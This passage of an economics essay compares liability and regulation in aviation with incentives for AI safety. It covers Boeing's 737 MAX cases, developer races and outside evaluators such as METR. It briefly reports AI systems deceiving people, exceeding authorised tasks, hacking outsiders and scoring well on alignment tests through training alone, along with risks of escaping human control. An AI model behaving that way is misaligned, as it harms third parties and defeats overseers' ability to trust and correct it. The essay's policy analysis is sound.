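Goldberg and Zipursky also think aircraft are a poor guide to other products. Much of what keeps an aircraft from crashing is also needed for it to fly at all, so its maker would work hard on safety even without lawsuits. Journalists and regulators can also learn from lawsuits about dangers they might otherwise miss, they argue. And they object on principle that someone burned by a toaster should be able to hold its maker to account if the maker ignored the risk of fire.

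In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reply to their critics that they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They add that these critics don't discuss the legal costs and cite no study in which liability reduced accidents.

The point about costs seems right, and it exposes a serious gap in the reply. But Goldberg and Zipursky reasonably complain that Polinsky and Shavell don't test markets as severely as they test courts. Audi's American sales fell by 69 per cent after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves, and a government study later attributed the acceleration to driver error, so customers can evidently punish a firm for a defect its product doesn't have. Airline passengers mostly return within months of a crash, so airlines face much less market pressure than the maker of Tylenol did. For airliners,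 Polinsky and Shavell's argument has to rest mainly on regulation and on airlines' own knowledge of the aircraft they buy.

Liability can make flying more dangerous if it raises the price of new aircraft. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, find that rising liability costs cut sales of new small aircraft by 90 per cent, so owners kept flying old ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Liability costs probably did not cause the whole fall in sales, because America also had two recessions in the early 1980s.

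### The right to sue and the careful pilot

In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old. Makers had been facing claims over aircraft built decades earlier. About two-thirds of the fleet was already old enough for the law to apply. Helland and Tabarrok used this change to test for moral hazard in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012).

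Reducing a manufacturer's liability normally makes the manufacturer less careful and its customers more careful, and the accident rate shows only the net effect. But the manufacturer of an 18-year-old aircraft settled its design long ago. If accidents fell when owners lost the right to sue, owners or pilots must have changed their behavior.

In their 2008 working paper, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok took 20,000 aircraft from the federal register, half of which had been in an accident between 1982 and 2003, and weighted them to represent the whole fleet. They tested whether aircraft over 18 years old became less likely to have an accident after 1994, relative to younger ones, allowing for the model, the year it was built and the normal effect of age. The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11 per cent, from roughly 1 in 135.

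A second comparison, limited to aircraft that turned 18 in different years after the law passed, gave almost the same result. When Helland and Tabarrok treated the law as if Congress had passed it in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft suggested a fall of about 15 per cent, but that could have been due to chance. Tabarrok's summary of the study, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), gives the published estimate as 13.6 per cent.

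Owners and pilots seem to have become more cautious. They retired old aircraft sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Pilots can do most to prevent accidents that don't involve a mechanical failure, and these fell markedly.

A pilot who takes risks endangers his aircraft and his passengers as well as himself, and after 1994 an injured passenger was more likely to seek damages from him. Liability rules could therefore affect how carefully he flew, even if it seems odd that he would risk his life more readily because his family could sue Cessna. The finding that accidents fell is more convincing than some of the evidence on how this happened. The working paper estimates that night flying fell by two-thirds, which is hard to believe, and its data on flying hours cover only two years after the law.

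Some of the improvement also came from owners flying less. They avoided accidents but lost trips they valued, although Shavell's model suggests that many of those trips weren't worth their full risk. The study also doesn't show that makers' liability is useless, because it holds the makers' behaviour fixed. A company designing an aircraft today can still be sued over it for 18 years.

Moral hazard is a much weaker objection to making airlines liable. A passenger can fasten a seat belt but can't check the engines or decide whether to fly through a storm. If victims can do so little to prevent accidents, strict liability loses one of its main disadvantages.

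### What an airline owes its passengers

On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 combines the two rules. It replaced the Warsaw system, which usually capped what families could recover. The convention makes an airline strictly liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on board, up to 151,880 special drawing rights (a little over $200,000). The International Monetary Fund calculates the value of these units from five major currencies. The limit started at 100,000 units and rises with inflation, most recently on 28 December 2024.

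Liability for losses above that sum has no upper limit, and the airline can avoid it only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which matters when the evidence is lost. Malaysia Airlines would struggle to prove that it wasn't negligent on Flight MH370, because nobody knows what happened.

The Convention does well on Shavell's fourth test. Families don't need to spend years proving fault to get the first $200,000, and the airline has little to gain by fighting them. A court can reduce the award for contributory negligence if a passenger's own carelessness contributed to the injury. The Convention also rules out punitive damages.

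The strict part is only about 1.5 per cent of the official $14.2 million value of a statistical life. How much a family can recover above it depends on national law, and courts often base damages largely on lost earnings. An airline may therefore owe far less for the death of a poor passenger than for the death of a rich one, even when both would have wanted the same protection.

### Premiums that ignore the careful airline

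An airline usually pays very little of this money itself, because it has insurance. Whether liability still gives the airline a reason to be careful depends on how the insurer sets its premium.

Suppose families recover $3 million for each death, so a crash that kills 150 passengers costs $450 million. An uninsured airline that halved a risk of one crash per 10 million flights would save an average of $22.50 per flight. An insured airline would save the same amount if its premium fell in proportion to its risk. But if the insurer bases premiums for 20 equal airlines on their combined record, all 20 share the saving, and the safer airline keeps only a twentieth of it, or about $1.13 per flight.

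Moses and Savage reported in 1990 that insurers usually set premiums on the record of the whole industry. One reason is that crashes are too rare for insurers or passengers to tell a safe airline from a slightly less safe one. Insurers can do better than passengers by inspecting maintenance and training, and they may now match premiums more closely to each airline's safety than they did in 1990. Even then, premiums responded somewhat to an airline's own crashes. Mitchell and Maloney attributed part of the fall in share prices after crashes to higher premiums. But a premium that rises only after a crash does little to reward an airline for improving its maintenance.

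Premiums set this way are more useful for measuring the industry's overall safety. Moses and Savage cite a study by Morrison and Winston that looked at what airlines paid for insurance and found no sign that deregulation had made flying more dangerous.

### Boeing after the crashes

Boeing can pay damages for a disaster, and after the two 737 MAX crashes it was clear that it would be sued. Liability should therefore be most effective at deterring firms like Boeing.

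In 2021 Boeing accepted responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in the civil case, and the families in that case gave up their claims to punitive damages. Boeing settled with nearly all of the victims' families, mostly for undisclosed sums. In November 2025 the first jury to decide a case awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. That is twice the official value of a statistical life. At the same rate, all 346 deaths would have cost Boeing $9.8 billion, but the undisclosed settlements may have been much smaller.

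In January 2021 the Justice Department criminally charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the MAX's flight-control system. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing improved its controls against fraud. Boeing also agreed to pay $2.5 billion, of which $1.77 billion went to airlines, $500 million to victims' families and $243.6 million to the government as a fine.

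Two days before the three years ended, the panel blew off the Alaska Airlines MAX 9. In May 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The deal required a second fine of $243.6 million and an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor, who had earlier written that Boeing's crime might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", rejected the deal that December. He objected to the role of diversity in choosing the monitor and to how little say the court would have.

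In May 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution. In return, Boeing promised to pay the second fine and another $444.5 million for the families, spend $455 million on safety and compliance, and hire a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest.

The fines were small for a deliberate fraud. The department based the first on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training for pilots. A fine equal to the gain removes the profit from cheating only if the cheat is certain to be caught. Shavell shows that when injurers sometimes escape liability, damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of being held liable. By the same logic, if one in four such deceptions is discovered, the first fine should have been about $970 million.

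Fines were a small part of what the two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing. The estimated $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees is more than four times the value of the 346 lives lost, at $14.2 million each. If the company had weighed that loss against the cost of making the flight-control system compare both of the aircraft's sensors instead of relying on one, it would have made the change. More severe penalties would probably have changed little, because penalties deter a firm only from risks it recognizes, and Boeing's engineers had persuaded themselves that pilots would cope with a malfunction.

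The people who made the decisions also paid little of the cost. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with about $62 million in pay and benefits. When shareholders sued the directors for neglecting safety, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement. Prosecutors charged only one person, a technical pilot named Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Polinsky and Shavell raise this problem in their reply to Goldberg and Zipursky, arguing that if only employees can be morally responsible, justice requires punishing them and not the firm.

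Governments and airlines also need Boeing. A company convicted of a crime can lose its government contracts, but the American armed forces could hardly do without Boeing, one of their largest suppliers. In March 2025, while the fraud case was still open, the government chose Boeing to build its next fighter, the F-47. Airlines that wanted to switch would have had to wait years for aircraft from Airbus, the only other large maker of airliners.

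This resembles the problem of the workshop that can't pay. If everyone knows that the government will never impose a penalty large enough to threaten Boeing's survival, the company can disregard the possibility of one, however much money it has. The $21 billion shows that this limit is high, so the limit matters less for two crashes than it would for something worse.

Governments can punish managers without endangering the company, which makes individual penalties attractive in a case like Boeing's. But a prosecutor has to prove what a particular person knew, and the company divided the work on the MAX among so many people that some of those who misjudged the danger may never have had all the facts.

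## What the analysis implies for AI companies

Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their 2019 paper, argued that the usual incentives for safety seem weaker in AI than in other industries. Buyers can't fully judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Many of the harms would fall on people who never use the product, and a disaster could cost more than the company could pay. Regulators would have to understand a technology that changes faster than their rules do, and a developer that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

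### A race between developers

Competition can make this worse if being first is valuable. Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $10 billion. If both test their models carefully, or both skip the tests, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips them, its chance rises to 80 per cent. A company that skips the tests also loses an average of $2 billion from accidents. Their expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

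| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 5, B 5 | A 2, B 6 |
| **A skips the tests** | A 6, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

Each company does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both tested. If accidents cost a careless company $4 billion instead of $2 billion, skipping the tests would no longer pay and the race would end. Askell and colleagues give much the same explanation for the drug industry, where companies also gain from being first, but regulators, courts and customers already make them bear more of the harm they cause.

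The argument depends on the first company to reach the market gaining a large advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company with a long lead also has less reason to trade safety for speed.

Will Hunt examined whether competition was overwhelming safety in aviation as companies started to use AI. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence of this and some evidence of a gentle race to the top. Companies were trying AI in maintenance and route planning before using it in flight controls, partly because certification was so slow. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines protested and Airbus withdrew it.

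Hunt's findings are reassuring about aviation, but we can infer little from them about companies that develop AI. Aircraft makers already faced certification, lawsuits and enormous losses after a crash, which put them in the $4 billion version of the game. AI developers may still be in the $2 billion version.

### Who pays for a safer model?

Most businesses that use AI pay a developer for access to a model and then adapt it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one such developer, the provider, and several business customers that compete with each other. In one example, the customers are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with the public. The chatbot saves them money, but it might give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, bears the cost of that mistake.

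The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale, before the fee, is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the amount of training by the provider, k is the amount the agency adds, and a is what the cost would be if training were perfect. The constant b measures how expensive the remaining mistakes are, and β how fast they decline with more training. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general training is less relevant to travel agencies than their own.

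Each agency adds training until a little more would cost as much as it saved. Part of its gain is business taken from rivals, whose losses it ignores, so competing agencies do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to five agencies, with β equal to 1, in the case where the agencies do some of the training themselves.

| Similarity of the agencies' services (0 = unrelated, 1 = identical) | Safety training compared with the best level for industry profit | Compared with the best level for industry and consumers together |
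|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Stronger competition doesn't always make the chatbots safer, because it also reduces the profits that agencies use to pay for training. The last column includes consumers' gains from buying the service but not any direct harm they suffer from the chatbot's mistakes.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose each of the five agencies would spend $4 million on training that the provider could do for all of them for a total of $12 million. The agencies bargain over their fees one at a time, and each keeps part of the $4 million it would save. If the provider gets half of each saving, it earns $10 million for work that costs $12 million, so it leaves the training to the agencies. The chatbots are just as safe, but the industry spends $8 million more than it needed to. If the training is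 too expensive for any agency to do alone, nobody does it and the chatbots are less safe.

Tsoy's model covers frequent, fairly minor mistakes and excludes catastrophic risks, so it can't show whether competition would make a developer more careful about biological weapons. It also assumes that regulators can enforce their rules perfectly. Under that assumption, a minimum standard never reduces safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market or make the agencies give up the chatbot.

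### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less comfortable result. In the simplest version of their model, a provider brings a product to safety level g and a specialist raises it to a final level s. Revenue increases with s, and the two companies share it. With some convenient numbers, their profits are

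provider: 2s − g²

specialist: 2s − (s − g)²

| Rule | Provider's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Finished product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Provider must reach 1.2 and finished product 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.16 | 3.39 |

A minimum safety level of 1.6 can lower safety in a market that would reach 2 without any rule. The provider can stop work because it knows the law will force the specialist to reach 1.6 alone. Without the rule, if the provider stopped work, the specialist would stop at 1 and the provider would lose revenue.

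In this example, both companies are better off when safety standards apply to both. Each company's safety work increases the other's revenue, but a company deciding alone ignores that benefit. The standards commit both to doing more safety work.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring, because the agencies in that model already make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. A weak rule therefore gives the provider no new opportunity to do less. In both models, regulating the provider as well as its customers can help. A law that covered only the uses of AI, and not the underlying AI models, would be the kind that backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model.

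### Do buyers reward safety?

Nobody seems to have measured what people pay for safer AI as carefully as economists have measured what they pay for air bags. Buyers should be willing to pay to avoid faults they notice. If a chatbot gives bad advice once in 1,000 conversations, an agency that handles 10,000 conversations a month will see about ten cases in that time. The agency can compare suppliers on that record far more easily than an airline passenger can compare crash rates.

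Subscribers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that mainly protect other people. Suppose a safeguard prevents a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people somewhere in the world. At a value of $14.2 million per statistical life, the safeguard is worth $142 million a year, or $14.20 per subscriber if the developer has 10 million subscribers. But those subscribers bear only 1/800 of the risk, because they are 10 million of the world's 8 billion people. Each should therefore be willing to pay only about 2 cents a year for her own protection.

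Buyers are also unlikely to notice whether such a safeguard works. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's report on its own models, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers that screen for dangerous chemical and biological requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and customers with ordinary requests had no reason to notice it.

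Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks companies can be made to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Amodei says customers sometimes have a similar effect, but he emphasizes them much less than recruits.

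That may be because skilled researchers know and care more about safety than customers do. Amodei also lists safety measures that cost Anthropic a lot commercially, including strong biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. These measures wouldn't have been so costly if buyers had paid enough for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations left the company little choice in several cases.

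### Holding back alone

OpenAI gave up a planned release in September 2026. Reuters (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, which is how well a model does what its developers intend. The model reportedly deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

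The decision counts against the simplest account of a race to the bottom, but a profit-seeking company might have made it anyway. Business customers don't want software that lies to them or exceeds its instructions. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A better test would be whether a company delays a model that customers love and that endangers only other people.

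Companies have made other sacrifices. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. But ABC News reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

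Amodei acknowledges the tension. A leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, but it also pushes them to go faster.

### Holding back together

If neither developer in the $10 billion race will test unless the other does, they could agree to test together. Askell and colleagues argue that such cooperation is more likely when the companies trust each other and share the gains from it, and when neither can win much by breaking the agreement or lose much if the other breaks it. It also helps if a race would hurt them both.

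Antitrust law makes an agreement among competitors risky. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

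The subscribers have a point, because a slowdown makes them wait longer for better models. An agreement to slow down can harm customers while protecting everyone else, and a company that wanted to avoid spending on research could use safety as an excuse. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate on safety while continuing to compete on research. Companies can do both when they share test results, much as airlines share data on hazards, but not when they agree to slow research, because that agreement limits the competition itself.

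A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of this problem, since companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a private bargain. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) questioned for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would at least know which conversations are safe to have.

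### Inspectors by invitation

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low.

In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason for accepting the rating will therefore weaken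 as the models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It did neither and let them publish their criticism. That is a much better result than Gujarat got from auditors whom the factories chose and paid. But the public can judge inspectors' independence only from what the company lets them publish.

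Anthropic has since changed the terms, as Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and many other internal documents. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

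METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. This difficulty is real, and worse than in aviation. An airline can warn its rivals about a confusing runway without helping them take its customers, but evidence of how an AI company speeds up its research also shows rivals how to do it.

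Like the NTSB, METR can criticise a company but can't overrule it. The FAA must at least respond to the NTSB's recommendations, while nobody has to respond to METR's.

AI companies also investigate their own accidents, whereas Boeing doesn't write the official findings on its own crashes. After Anthropic's model Claude hacked outsiders, the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, it later walked the letter back.

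Painter (2026) said in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Compulsory reporting would help, but a company's report on its own incident is a poor substitute for an independent investigation.

### An FAA for AI

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating advanced AI much as the FAA regulates aircraft. Developers would have to submit models above a computing threshold for outside testing. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and AI research that could make those dangers grow faster. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

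Amodei's November essay goes further, proposing legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. One proposal would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it would deny people the benefits of AI and that authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

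The June proposal would let either a government agency or licensed private organisations do the testing. If developers could choose their own testers, the government would need reforms like Gujarat's to keep the testers honest. But few people can evaluate the most advanced models, and many of those people work for the developers.

Testers also need standards to test against. Without airworthiness standards, the FAA would have to rely on its inspectors' opinions. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a framework that OpenAI published shortly before Amodei's June essay for describing the overriding of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, the danger thresholds or the organisations that would do the assessing.

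### Suing before the disaster

Federal investigators and private groups have begun to use existing law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which suits cases where a company misleads its customers about safety but is less obviously suited to protecting people who never bought the product.

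In November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued five developers in San Francisco to block further work on the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026). The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger to humanity. They are asking a judge to do a regulator's job by deciding in advance which research is too dangerous. Courts are usually better at deciding who should pay for harm that has already happened.

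Ordinary liability law may constrain AI companies more than they expect. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio. Most tugboats lacked one too, but the court still found the owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, an AI company that skipped a cheap and effective test couldn't defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. Voluntary safety standards can also influence what a court considers reasonable.

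Liability is weakest for the largest disasters. If each death is valued at $14.2 million, a million deaths amount to $14.2 trillion, so a company worth $1 trillion could pay for only about 7 per cent of the harm it caused. Insurance can't fill a gap that big. American law deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by capping the industry's liability at the insurance available. Kierans and colleagues suggest using a cap to persuade AI companies to accept certification. This would give up some deterrence in exchange for inspection, and the exchange is worthwhile only if the inspectors know what to look for.

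### Where AI is unlike aviation

Aircraft engineers have a long list of ways an aircraft can fail, and can calculate the chance of many of them from the failure rates of parts. AI developers have nothing comparable. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting engine parts.

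Testing also misses rare faults. A model that does something dangerous once in a million tasks has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials. If people then give it a billion tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about a thousand times a day.

AI developers also work much faster than aircraft makers. Boeing waited eight years between the MAX 7's first test flights and its approval. OpenAI replaced its shelved model in about two months. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's July models in November, almost four months after the date it covered and longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests waiting. Evaluators inside the company could start sooner, but they would still have to finish before the next model made their work obsolete.

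Approval before release might also come too late. An airliner can't harm passengers until it starts carrying them, but Kierans and colleagues warn that an AI company might use its best models internally for months, where outside regulators can't see them. Someone could also steal a model before its release. The FAA's factory inspections are a better precedent here than its certification of finished aircraft.

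The possible losses are different too. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents since powered flight began, according to Higgins. The industry learned from those accidents one at a time, and could still correct its mistakes after even the worst of them. Amodei warns of biological weapons that could threaten millions of people, a risk nobody should plan to learn about by trial and error. He also expects the comparison with aircraft to fail if AI becomes more like nuclear material, and says much stricter rules might then be necessary.

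### The case against heavy regulation

Regulators can easily write the wrong rules for a new technology. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the main dangers would take, so detailed rules could have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real problems. The 1,500-hour rule for co-pilots may be a similar mistake in aviation.

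The case for new regulation is fairly weak for faults that buyers notice. Business customers can test a chatbot, switch suppliers or demand compensation in their contracts. A travel agency probably knows more than a regulator would about what makes its chatbot good enough.

Regulation can also protect large companies from small ones. If outside testing costs $50 million per model, a developer that earns $50 billion a year would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue to test one model, while a developer that earns $100 million would spend half. Amodei's computing threshold would exempt many smaller developers, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026).

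Anthropic has given critics some reason to suspect it of regulatory capture. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that Congress should override state safety laws only with a federal law at least as strong as the company's own proposal. Mowshowitz writes that a draft Anthropic bill, which later leaked, would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Critics also objected that the draft made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. But capture doesn't explain the whole plan, because its rules would let outsiders delay Anthropic's own models.

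Delaying a model can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great benefits without arguing for them, but those benefits affect whether a delay is worthwhile. If a new model would save 1,000 lives a year in medicine, holding it back for 90 days would mean about 250 more deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it removed a 1-in-4,000 chance of a disaster that killed a million people. Someone who thinks the risk is that high, and that 90 days of testing would remove it, should support the delay, but nobody can show that either is true with today's tests.
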